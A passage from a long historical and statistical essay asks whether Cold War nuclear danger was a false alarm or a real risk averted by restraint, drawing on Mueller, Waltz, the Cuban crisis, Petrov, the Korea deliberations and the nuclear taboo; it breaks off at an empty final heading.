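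Many well-informed people in the 1940s and 1950s believed they were living at a decisive time. Their belief is weaker evidence the more often people believe the same thing at ordinary times. MacAskill (2019) supposes that people at a decisive time would certainly see signs of it, and that one ordinary century in a hundred would produce equally convincing signs. Seeing the signs would then raise a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. If one ordinary century in five produced them, the probability would rise to only about 1 in 20,000.

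He thinks one in a hundred is too low, given how momentous the Reformation or the world wars must have seemed. In ancient China, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". In 1830 the historian Thomas Macaulay, whom Ord quotes, wrote that all earlier generations had thought society was at a turning point, "with just as much apparent reason".

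The atomic scientists had a better reason than Li Si to think their generation was decisive, because there was now a new physical means of destroying hundreds of cities. But for anyone who has examined that reason, the fact that Einstein and Russell found it convincing adds little further evidence. The two also did not reach their views independently, since they read the same reports and signed each other's statements.

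The early nuclear age is another case of a generation wrongly thinking itself decisive only if the danger was a false alarm. If human choices prevented a war, the belief in the danger was correct, and if the risk continues, the outcome is not yet known. A sceptic who might cite the period as such a mistake first has to show from the crises themselves that war was never likely. MacAskill's examples of technologies whose dangers people exaggerated include nuclear power, trains and bicycles, but not nuclear weapons, and he names the Cold War as a candidate for one of the most influential times in the past.

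## False alarm: the case that nuclear war was never likely, and the close calls against it

People who call the warnings a false alarm have to explain why two hostile governments with thousands of nuclear weapons were never likely to use them. The two best-known explanations contradict each other. John Mueller, the political scientist who collected the polls on expectations of war, argues that leaders did not want to repeat the Second World War and that the bomb hardly mattered. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, argued that the bomb kept the peace. Both arguments mainly explain why no government would choose to start a war. Their critics point to close calls, in which a crisis, accident or false warning might have started a nuclear war that nobody had planned.

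### Mueller: nobody wanted another world war

Mueller argues in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the peace after 1945 might well have held even without nuclear weapons. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and few leaders who had lived through it could contemplate another. The United States and the Soviet Union were its main winners, so neither had a grievance worth a world war. Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over invading major powers. Leaders on both sides also expected any fighting between them to escalate, whereas the governments that started the two world wars had hoped to win quickly.

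Winston Churchill said in 1950 that only the American bomb protected Europe from a Soviet attack. Mueller replies that American factories would have deterred Stalin too. During the Second World War, the United States had supplied the Soviet Union with 409,526 trucks and more than half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier. If the Soviet army had overrun Western Europe, it would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains and no way to stop the United States from mobilising against it.

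Mueller also uses the Korean War as evidence. Stalin at least acquiesced in the North Korean attack in 1950, even though the United States had a vast lead in atomic weapons. Mueller credits the American response with discouraging further attacks of this kind, because it showed how easily a small war could become a large one.

Mueller compares a conventional world war and a nuclear war to jumps from the fifth floor and the fiftieth. The higher jump is more frightening, but people who are reasonably content will not make either. Mueller has strong evidence about what leaders wanted, but that evidence and the comparison both leave out accidental war. A faulty sensor could not have mobilised ten million soldiers, but once missiles existed, a false warning could have led a government to fire them within minutes.

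His one concession about deliberate war is that nuclear weapons would probably have made it less likely if a reckless fanatic like Hitler had taken over a major power. He calls this "extra insurance against unlikely calamity" and thinks the world never needed it.

Thirty years later, Mueller (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, listed disasters that experts had predicted but that never happened. In 1960, for example, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated," Mueller concludes. But the risk could also have been serious and survived with only ordinary luck, since people who face a one-in-three risk escape it two times out of three. The record counts heavily against Snow's certainty, but much less against an estimate that the chance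 of nuclear war was 20 or 30 per cent. Mueller also allows that awareness of the dangers led governments to adopt better safety practices, which supports the view that a real danger was averted more than it supports his own.

### Waltz and Gaddis: the weapons kept the peace

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, gave two reasons for the peace. There were only two great powers, so each knew exactly whom to watch, and both had nuclear weapons. He argued that the closer a government comes to winning something important from a nuclear-armed enemy, the more likely the enemy is to retaliate. Retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attack, because even a modest chance of losing several cities outweighs almost any gain. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, concluded that the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero."

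Waltz agreed with Mueller that the world wars had taught hard lessons, but he thought governments were bad at learning them. Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler each expanded until a coalition formed to stop him, and each new conqueror believed he could avoid his predecessors' fate. Given how deeply the superpowers distrusted each other, Waltz thought in earlier times one of their crises would have led to war.

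The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave this period its usual name, the "long peace". In a 1986 article that International Policy Digest quotes, he wrote that the Cold War had produced the century's longest period of stability among the great powers. He gave nuclear weapons part of the credit, arguing that they discouraged the optimism with which governments had started earlier wars. Gaddis only partly supports Waltz's view, because he thought several other factors had also moderated the rivalry, as Shattan notes in a review, *The Long Peace, by John Lewis Gaddis*.

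Mueller and Waltz agree that a great-power war was unlikely, but Mueller thinks the peace would have held without the bomb. Waltz warned in 2010, according to The National Interest's *A TNI Classic*, that abolishing the weapons would make the world safe for another world war. The two arguments can't be reconciled by saying that the peace had several causes, each sufficient alone, because the bomb would then have been unnecessary and Waltz's main claim would be false.

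Waltz also agreed with the atomic scientists that the bomb had transformed international politics, though he thought it had done so for the better. His explanation works only if leaders are terrified of nuclear war. It can show that the scientists overstated how likely a war was, but it gives no reason to think they overstated how bad it would be. Their warnings may even have added to the fear on which deterrence depends.

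The early nuclear age is also a difficult period for Waltz's argument. He thought deterrence was reliable when neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. That condition was least secure in the early nuclear age, when the Soviet long-range force was small and vulnerable. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn 2026) reports that Kennedy's advisers briefed him on an option for a nuclear first strike during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Kennedy did not order the strike, and Waltz could argue that even a small chance of losing New York was enough to deter him.

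Conflicts between India and Pakistan have since tested the theory. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *Rationality and Nuclear Weapons* cites a 2000 interview in which Waltz said that the two countries, now both nuclear-armed, could no longer fight even a conventional war over Kashmir. They had fought one in the Kargil district the year before. In 2025 they fought what Bunn describes as the first large-scale aerial combat between nuclear-armed states, with missile and drone strikes. Both conflicts ended without nuclear use, as Waltz would have expected, but they show that nuclear weapons do not prevent all serious fighting between countries that have them.

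### Whether eighty years of peace is long enough

Mueller and Waltz both start from the absence of great-power war since 1945. Several statisticians and political scientists have asked whether that absence needs explaining. Great-power wars are rare, so long gaps between them will sometimes occur by chance.

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, counted the wars of the past five centuries that involved the whole international system. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* reports that he found about two per century, or a 2 per cent chance each year. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in the 81 years since 1945 is about one in five (0.98^81). The probability falls to one in twenty, the usual threshold for ruling out chance, after about 150 years. Braumoeller says the peace would have to last that long to establish a trend.

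Cirillo and Taleb (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, using 565 conflicts over two thousand years. They found that large wars in the past five centuries seem to have started at random, at a steady average rate. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives an average wait of 136 years for a war with at least 10 million casualties. If that is right, a seventy-year gap has about a 60 per cent chance of occurring by luck.

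Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used simulations to test whether chance could explain the relative peace after the Second World War. He took the starting dates of the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical record. Only five large wars, defined as those that killed at least 26,625 people in battle, began between 1940 and 2003. That is one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years before 1940. But 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful. Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

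People have mistaken a gap between wars for a trend before. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, quotes the Victorian historian Henry Buckle, who argued that war was declining because Britain had been at peace for nearly forty years. The survey goes too far, though, in adding that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". The peace since 1945 would have been certain if great-power war had become impossible that year, but had a one-in-five chance at Braumoeller's rate. That fivefold difference is evidence of a change, but too weak to convince someone who started out sceptical.

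Other researchers have found signs of a change. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) examined the sizes of all wars between states, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the largest. They found that the distribution of battle deaths most probably shifted around 1950. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the shift might instead date from 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War. In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) found several changes, including some around the world wars and another late in the twentieth century. These findings are compatible with Clauset's, because he ruled out only a dramatic change.

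Braumoeller also measured how often countries used force against each other and found essentially no change over two centuries, after adjusting for the growing number of countries that might plausibly fight. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined, objected in National Geographic that this measure lumps trivial shots together with major wars. Even Braumoeller makes an exception for Western Europe after 1945, according to a review published by ISSF. The exception is important because both world wars involved fighting among Western European powers.

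We cannot use the counts of wars to decide between Mueller and Waltz, because the memory of the Second World War and the bomb both date from 1945. The counts also include only wars that happened, so they give no direct estimate of how close a crisis came to war, which requires studying the crises themselves.

### Cuba, October 1962

In the summer of 1962 Khrushchev began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and to offset the American lead in long-range missiles. Nuclear weapons, which Waltz credits with keeping the peace, therefore also caused the crisis.

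An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. Many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike, and his military chiefs wanted to invade as well. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he announced on television on 22 October. It gave Khrushchev time to reconsider but did not remove the missiles already in Cuba. On 26 October Khrushchev offered in a private letter to remove them if the United States promised not to invade. The next day he added a public demand that the Americans remove their own missiles from Turkey.

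Saturday 27 October was the most dangerous day of the crisis. A Soviet missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Another U-2, on a flight to the North Pole, strayed over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to escort it home. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a bomber. On the evening of the 27th, the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, told the Soviet ambassador privately that the missiles in Turkey would go within a few months. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba.

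Kennedy did not know how many Soviet troops were in Cuba, or that they had short-range nuclear weapons. American intelligence estimated that there were roughly 10,000 troops, but there were about 42,000, with nearly a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. The journalist Michael Dobbs, in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), describes how Soviet troops moved nuclear cruise missiles into position near the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay during the night of 26 October. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned about the short-range warheads only in 1992, at a conference in Havana. If Kennedy had accepted the military chiefs' advice to bomb and then invade, the Soviet troops could have used these warheads against the invasion fleet or a beachhead.

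Khrushchev was also poorly informed. He had not ordered the attack on Anderson's plane, and he could not tell whether Kennedy would retaliate or how firmly Kennedy controlled his generals. He received reports that an invasion was imminent. He did not know about Kennedy's fallback plan, in which the United Nations would publicly propose exchanging the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, revealed the plan 25 years later.

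Some of what historians have since learned makes the Cuban missile crisis look less dangerous. Moscow had instructed its commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without permission, and Kennedy and Khrushchev were both more willing to compromise than they appeared. Mueller includes Cuba among the crises that ended at "rather low rungs" of escalation, and he thinks Khrushchev's memories of two world wars affected him as much as the thought of a nuclear one. The two leaders' behavior fits this view, but an order from Moscow could not physically prevent an officer in Cuba from firing, and during the crisis a Soviet officer shot down an American plane without Moscow's approval.

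### The submarine B-59

Neither leader controlled what happened that Saturday aboard B-59, one of four Soviet diesel submarines near the blockade. The American navy did not know that each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. American destroyers found B-59 and dropped small practice charges to signal it to surface. The Pentagon had sent Moscow a description of the signals, but it apparently never reached the submarines. B-59's crew had been short of air and fresh water for days, in compartments hotter than 45 °C.

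The best-known account of what followed comes from Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer aboard. He recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to get the nuclear torpedo ready. According to Orlov, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

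Orlov described a consultation rather than the vote of the popular version, in which three officers had to agree and Arkhipov alone refused. Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the National Security Archive, collected other submariners' recollections in a 2005 article. Some of the submariners doubted that Savitsky had ever given the order. They also disagreed about whether their instructions allowed them to fire without permission from Moscow. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the worst moment came later, after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their guns nearby, which the captain could have taken for an attack.

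According to Orlov, the exhausted captain had begun preparing to use a nuclear weapon, but sceptics dispute that he went that far. On either account, the crew had a nuclear torpedo and no contact with Moscow while American forces harassed them, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew about it.

### What Kennedy's odds are worth

Kennedy's estimate of between one in three and even comes from a 1965 biography by his aide Theodore Sorensen. Writers often cite it as the chance of nuclear war, as Bunn does, but Sorensen's wording refers only to the Soviets going all the way to war.

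Kennedy's estimate is good evidence of how the crisis felt to the best-informed man in Washington, but weaker evidence of the real odds. He did not know about the short-range warheads or the nuclear torpedoes, which would have raised his estimate, or what Khrushchev was thinking, which might have lowered it. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, attended the same meetings and later judged that the risk of nuclear war had been small, because both leaders were cautious and had the final say. He added that even a very small risk of nuclear war was too large for comfort.

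### Goldsboro and the false warning of 1983

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of several megatons. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps that normally lead to an explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the arming mechanisms, wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have bypassed it. The other bomb hit the ground at high speed, and investigators found its switch in the "armed" position, though other parts of its arming mechanism had not operated.

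An explosion at Goldsboro would have been a terrible accident, but it would not necessarily have started a war. American leaders would have had to mistake it for a Soviet attack, even though there was no particular crisis at the time and their own missing bomber would have explained it. Goldsboro is better evidence about the safety of the bombs than about the chance of war.

The false warning of 26 September 1983 could have led to war more directly. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the system. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered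 the warning.

Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. If he had reported an attack, senior officers would have had to believe him, probably without confirmation from ground radar, and the Soviet leadership would have had to decide within minutes to fire. Someone could have stopped the process at either step. But relations with the United States were very bad, since Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner weeks before, and Petrov thought that some of his colleagues would have passed the warning on.

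### Luck or working safeguards

In 2014 the London policy institute Chatham House published *Too Close for Comfort*, by Patricia Lewis, Heather Williams and colleagues. They examined thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002 and concluded that the risk of nuclear use had been higher than most people thought. They also found that in several cases individuals had prevented disaster by using their own judgement, sometimes against procedure.

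In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan gave a theoretical reason to expect such incidents. Nuclear forces are complicated, and their parts affect one another quickly, so small failures can combine in ways nobody planned for. Extra safety devices can add to the problem. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and the sabotage alarm went off at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm. Pilots there believed war had begun and ran to fighters armed with nuclear missiles, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

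Benoît Pelopidas, a co-author of the Chatham House report, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that scholars and officials give too much credit to good management. He counts an outcome as lucky if it did not depend on control over the weapons, or happened despite a failure of that control. He also points out that the surviving records are incomplete, and that officials have reasons to remember themselves as having been in control.

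The French analyst Bruno Tertrais reached the opposite conclusion in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017). He reviewed 25 crises and 12 technical incidents and found that none had come very close to nuclear war. Leaders had been careful, operators had checked doubtful warnings, and safety devices had worked. On this view, the switch at Goldsboro worked as designed, and Petrov was at his post so that a person could question the computer.

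Part of the disagreement is about words. Tertrais counts a sensible officer as a safeguard, while Pelopidas may count the same officer as luck. A better test is whether someone else in the same job would probably have done the same thing. Checking a warning against radar passes because it was routine, but Petrov's decision passes less clearly. Goldsboro is a mixed case, since one switch worked, but the state of the other suggests that nobody should have relied on such a switch alone.

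Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) observes that in their long debate, Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. This is true of the future, but it does not show that any particular past incident nearly caused a war. The fighters at Volk Field probably did not come close to causing one, because they were there to shoot down bombers over North America.

### From a list of close calls to a chance of war

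A list of close calls isn't enough to estimate the danger, because the expected number of wars is the number of close calls multiplied by the average chance that each would lead to war. If *N* close calls each had the same independent chance *p* of leading to war, the chance of at least one war would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is roughly *N* times *p* when the result is small. The table applies this to the thirteen cases in the Chatham House report and to Tertrais's 37.

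| Chance that each escalates | Chance of war from 13 cases | Chance of war from 37 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 75% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.13% | 0.37% |

Nearly tripling the number of close calls at most triples the estimated chance of war, while disagreement about how likely each one was to escalate can change the estimate several hundredfold. Historians who discover another dozen false warnings will therefore add little unless they can also show how many more things had to go wrong for each to lead to war.

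The chance that a false warning leads to war is the product of the chances of each step toward it. Suppose, for illustration, that another officer in Petrov's place in 1983 had a one-in-two chance of reporting an attack, that his superiors had a one-in-five chance of believing the report without radar confirmation, and that the leadership then had a one-in-ten chance of firing. The chance of war would have been one in a hundred. Petrov's decision would have mattered a great deal, but war would have been unlikely even without it.

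The absence of nuclear war also limits how high the average risk per episode can have been. If each of Tertrais's 37 episodes had carried a one-in-ten risk, the world would have had only a 2 per cent chance of getting through them all. This calculation ignores the fact that people killed in such a war could not have compiled the list. The record is easily consistent with an average risk of one in a hundred, but it gives little basis for telling that apart from one in ten thousand.

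The calculation wrongly treats the cases as equal and independent. Accidents are more likely to happen and to escalate during a crisis, a point Bunn takes from Sagan. Forces are on alert, crews are tired, and commanders expect an attack. In an ordinary week, the lost U-2 over Siberia would have been a diplomatic embarrassment. On 27 October it coincided with the shooting down of Anderson's plane and the pursuit of B-59, and each would have made the others harder to interpret as accidents.

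Most of the risk therefore probably came from a few periods of high tension, especially the Cuban crisis. If that crisis had even a 5 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, it was as dangerous as fifty one-in-a-thousand incidents. Anyone defending the false-alarm reading has to argue that the chance was low in October 1962. Mueller and Waltz offer good reasons to think that neither leader would have deliberately ordered an attack. They say much less about a submarine captain who thought the war had started, or an invasion force landing among nuclear weapons that nobody in Washington knew about.

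A risk of a few per cent is consistent with what historians now know about the two leaders' caution, and Kennedy's estimate of one in three is too, though less easily. If the risk was 2 per cent, nuclear war was unlikely even in the worst week of the Cold War, and those who had called it inevitable were wrong. But a 2 per cent chance of a war that kills 200 million people means four million expected deaths, and a government that knew of such a risk would have had good reason to treat it as an emergency.

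## Danger averted: whether deliberate restraint made the difference

Nuclear war could have been a real danger without anyone having averted it, since most dangers with a one-in-fifty chance of happening don't happen, whatever people do. The claim that the danger was averted has three parts: governments seriously considered using nuclear weapons, particular choices prevented their use, and the warnings helped produce those choices. If each part is 70 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the whole claim has about a one-in-three chance of being true.

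Kennedy and Khrushchev's caution over Cuba is the obvious example of restraint, but each faced an enemy who could retaliate. Earlier, American leaders had discussed dropping atomic bombs on North Korean, Chinese and Vietnamese forces, which had no such weapons. Deterrence was much weaker in those cases, so they are a better test of whether anything else held leaders back.

### Truman takes control

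In July 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, formally approved the plan for the atomic attacks on Japan. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, the army's chief of staff prohibited the release of another bomb on Japan without the president's express authority, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) recounts that Truman told his cabinet the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

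In 1946 Truman gave custody of the bombs to the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission and kept sole authority over their use. He later refused to hand them to the armed forces, telling the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, that "this isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein (2025) argues that Truman's reaction to the bombings became the major reason nobody has used the bomb in war since. The evidence about Truman's feelings is strong, but he also ordered the development of the hydrogen bomb and a huge expansion of the arsenal. A rule that only the president can order a nuclear attack also does not prevent one if the president is willing to order it.

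Truman called a halt to the atomic bombing after he had seen reports and photographs of what the bombs had done. The scientists' earlier warnings do not explain his change of mind. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, including Szilard and Rabinowitch, had urged the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. Their memorandum, the Franck report, suggested that the bomb might become like poison gas, which governments could not use because the public would disapprove, but the government went ahead anyway.

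### Korea

Truman again considered using the bomb after China entered the Korean War in late 1950. When he told reporters that its use was under active consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to object. Truman also sent nuclear weapon components to Guam as a signal to China and the Soviet Union, although he regarded using nuclear weapons as virtually taboo, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. By November 1951 a majority of American voters supported using atomic weapons in Korea, according to Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*, so public opinion was not holding him back.

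Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, was more willing to use atomic weapons. At a National Security Council meeting on 11 February, he suggested using them in the area around Kaesong, a neutral zone that the American commander said was full of enemy troops (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953)). His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and wanted to break down this "false distinction". By 31 March, according to the *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting*, Eisenhower thought using atomic weapons would be worthwhile if it won a substantial victory. He and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on their use had to be destroyed, though Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out using them for the time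 being.

General J. Lawton Collins, the army's chief of staff, had military doubts about using the bomb. The *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* from a meeting that spring records him saying that the enemy was dug in along 150 miles of front, and that recent tests had shown men in good trenches could survive close to an explosion. American forces depended on the ports of Pusan and Inchon, which would be ideal targets if the Soviet Union retaliated. Paul Nitze of the State Department saw "no unshakeable policy barrier" to using the bomb, but he wanted to weigh the advantages against the trouble with allies. He also warned that a disappointing result would make the rest of the stockpile less frightening.

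At the council's 144th meeting, on 13 May, Eisenhower wondered whether atomic weapons might be cheaper than shipping ordinary shells to the front. Walter Bedell Smith, standing in for Dulles, expected that extending the war beyond Korea would break up NATO, at least temporarily. A week later, at the 145th meeting, the council nevertheless adopted a plan as a "general guide" in case the truce talks failed and the council decided to expand the war. The plan required attacks outside Korea and the use of atomic bombs. Eisenhower worried most that the Soviet air force might bomb Japan's cities.

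The two sides signed an armistice on 27 July. The minutes clearly show that using nuclear weapons was a real option, but they do not show the president deciding against it. His plan called for using the bomb if the talks failed, and they succeeded. Dulles later claimed that American nuclear threats had produced the agreement. Many historians give more weight to Stalin's death in March, after which the Soviet leadership wanted to end the war. On either account, the plan went unused partly because of choices made by the other side.

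### Indochina and the Taiwan Strait

In the spring of 1954 Vietnamese communist forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Pentagon planners concluded that three small atomic bombs could break the siege, and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, favoured American air strikes. Eisenhower would not intervene without the support of Congress and the British, and neither gave it, so he never had to decide whether to use the bomb. The historian Stephen Ambrose reported that Eisenhower refused to use "those awful things" against Asians for a second time in less than ten years. Later researchers have cast doubt on Ambrose's accounts of his interviews with Eisenhower, so the quotation is weak evidence of deliberate restraint.

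That September, China began shelling Quemoy and Matsu, small islands off its coast that the rival Chinese government on Taiwan still held. Dulles told reporters in December that American policy would gradually treat atomic weapons as conventional ones on the battlefield. In March 1955 Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them as one would use a bullet. China offered to negotiate the next month.

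China resumed shelling Quemoy in August 1958, and American commanders' plans assumed early atomic strikes on Chinese airfields. Eisenhower told them to rely on conventional weapons at first and kept the nuclear decision for himself. American warships escorted supply convoys towards the island, and the attempt to starve out the garrison failed. Of the Asian crises, this one offers the best evidence of deliberate restraint, because Eisenhower held back a nuclear plan that his commanders had ready.

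### Taboo or prudence

Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 to a taboo, which she defines as the belief that nobody may use them first, not just the fact that nobody has. People in 1945 had two precedents for how to regard the bomb. They could treat it as an ordinary part of city bombing, which both sides had practised, or leave it largely unused, like poison gas, as the Franck report had hoped.

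She identifies four ways the second view gained ground. Protesters put pressure on governments. States tried to discredit weapons in which their rivals were ahead. In 1950, for example, the Soviet Union promoted the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb, which by her figures gathered 500 million signatures. Individual leaders such as Truman acted on conscience. Finally, each crisis that passed without nuclear use made any later use look more like breaking a rule. The United Nations also helped in 1948 by defining a new category, weapons of mass destruction, that grouped atomic bombs with chemical and biological weapons.

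Her best evidence is that Eisenhower's government tried to get rid of the taboo and failed. From 1953 it included small nuclear weapons in all its military plans and tried to persuade the public that they were like any other weapons. In May 1957 Dulles conceded that world opinion was not ready, and that using them in a local war would make the United States look like "a ruthless military power". Officials would hardly have spent years fighting the taboo if it did not exist.

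The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers the term "tradition of non-use". In a 2009 book, he argues that leaders held back mainly because using the bomb would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent for others. Scott Sagan also thinks prudence explains more than morality. Tannenwald replies that leaders talked about a taboo and felt bound by it.

Judging by the Korean minutes, the men in the room were guided more by prudence than by a taboo. They discussed targets, costs and retaliation, and nobody called the bomb unthinkable. But they also considered other people's moral revulsion. After the armistice, the British and French still resisted any automatic use of the bomb if fighting resumed, and Dulles told the council that Churchill expected "a world-wide revulsion" if the United States used it first (Office of the Historian). A taboo among allies and voters can therefore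 restrain a leader who does not share it and sees it as just another practical difficulty. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a 2025 review essay, similarly objects that sorting explanations into "rationalist" and "normative" hides several distinct routes to non-use.

Allied governments also had a selfish motive, because they expected a war between the superpowers to be fought on their territory. Hiroshima and Soviet propaganda contributed at least as much as the scientists did to the revulsion at nuclear weapons in 1953, since the large protest movements began only after the Castle Bravo test of 1954.

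Tannenwald also allows for chance. She suggests that the taboo might have developed differently, or not at all, if Eisenhower had been president before Truman. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), she had already attributed non-use partly to "sheer luck".

### What the survey experiments measured

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino tested the nuclear taboo on the American public. They gave respondents a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a Syrian laboratory, which the United States could destroy with conventional or nuclear missiles. Both attacks would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional attack's chance varied at random between groups.

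| Chance that the conventional attack succeeds | Respondents preferring the nuclear attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 19% |
| 70% | about 39% |
| 45% | about 51% |

Only a fifth of people chose nuclear weapons when the two attacks were equally good. Roughly half should have done so if they had felt no aversion to them, so there was some aversion, but for many people a better chance of success outweighed it. The researchers conclude that Americans mostly judge nuclear use by its military usefulness. In 2017 Sagan and Valentino described a hypothetical war with Iran in which an invasion would kill 20,000 Americans. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred to end the war with a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians.

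Similar experiments are relevant to Dulles's fear of foreign opinion. NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper for Truman, predicted that most Americans would support a nuclear war against the Soviet Union and that people abroad would be more doubtful (Schwartz 2024). Schwartz's own surveys in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, found between 37 and 54 per cent support for nuclear attacks, and people were no more critical when another country had carried them out.

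These results undermine the hope that public opinion will prevent nuclear use today, but they are weaker evidence about the 1950s. None of the imaginary targets in Schwartz's surveys had nuclear weapons, whereas Europeans in 1953 feared that a war in Asia would end with bombs on their own cities. The experiments also measured the first reactions of ordinary people, who do not have to give the order or live with having given it. Truman's approval of bombing Hiroshima was likewise a first reaction, formed before he saw what the bombing involved.

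### The campaign against testing

By opposing nuclear tests, the scientists could demand something smaller than the abolition of war, which a government could grant. In April 1957 the physician Albert Schweitzer broadcast an appeal against the radioactivity from tests. The next month Linus Pauling, an American chemist who had signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, began a petition, which he took to the United Nations in January 1958 with more than 9,000 scientists' signatures. New groups such as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in the United States and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain organised marches, and some protesters sailed into the test zones. Western governments put peace groups under surveillance and reassured the public about radiation, sometimes with claims they knew to be false.

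In August 1958 Eisenhower told advisers enthusiastic about new bombs that the weapons were tremendously powerful, but less powerful than world opinion. That month he offered to suspend testing, and by November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962. *Out of the nuclear shadow* (Mian, 2015) describes how Pauling picketed the White House on 28 April and again the next day, then went inside for a dinner Kennedy was giving for Nobel laureates. The US atmospheric tests continued until November.

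Checking compliance was the main technical obstacle to a permanent ban on nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere, but a small one underground looked much like an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, but the Soviet government regarded them as spies. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a choice between a complete ban with inspections and a partial ban without them. The Soviet government rejected both, but in July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a partial ban, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days.

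The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It did not limit the building or use of warheads or missiles, and any member could withdraw with three months' notice. France and China refused to sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, judges that the treaty did little to slow the growth of arsenals but did respond to worldwide concern about fallout.

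In June 1963 the superpowers had also agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their leaders, to make war by accident or misunderstanding less likely. Strategists had suggested such a link years earlier, but governments acted only after the Cuban crisis, when Kennedy and Khrushchev had waited hours for each other's messages. They acted mostly because the crisis had frightened the leaders themselves.

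### Who deserves the credit

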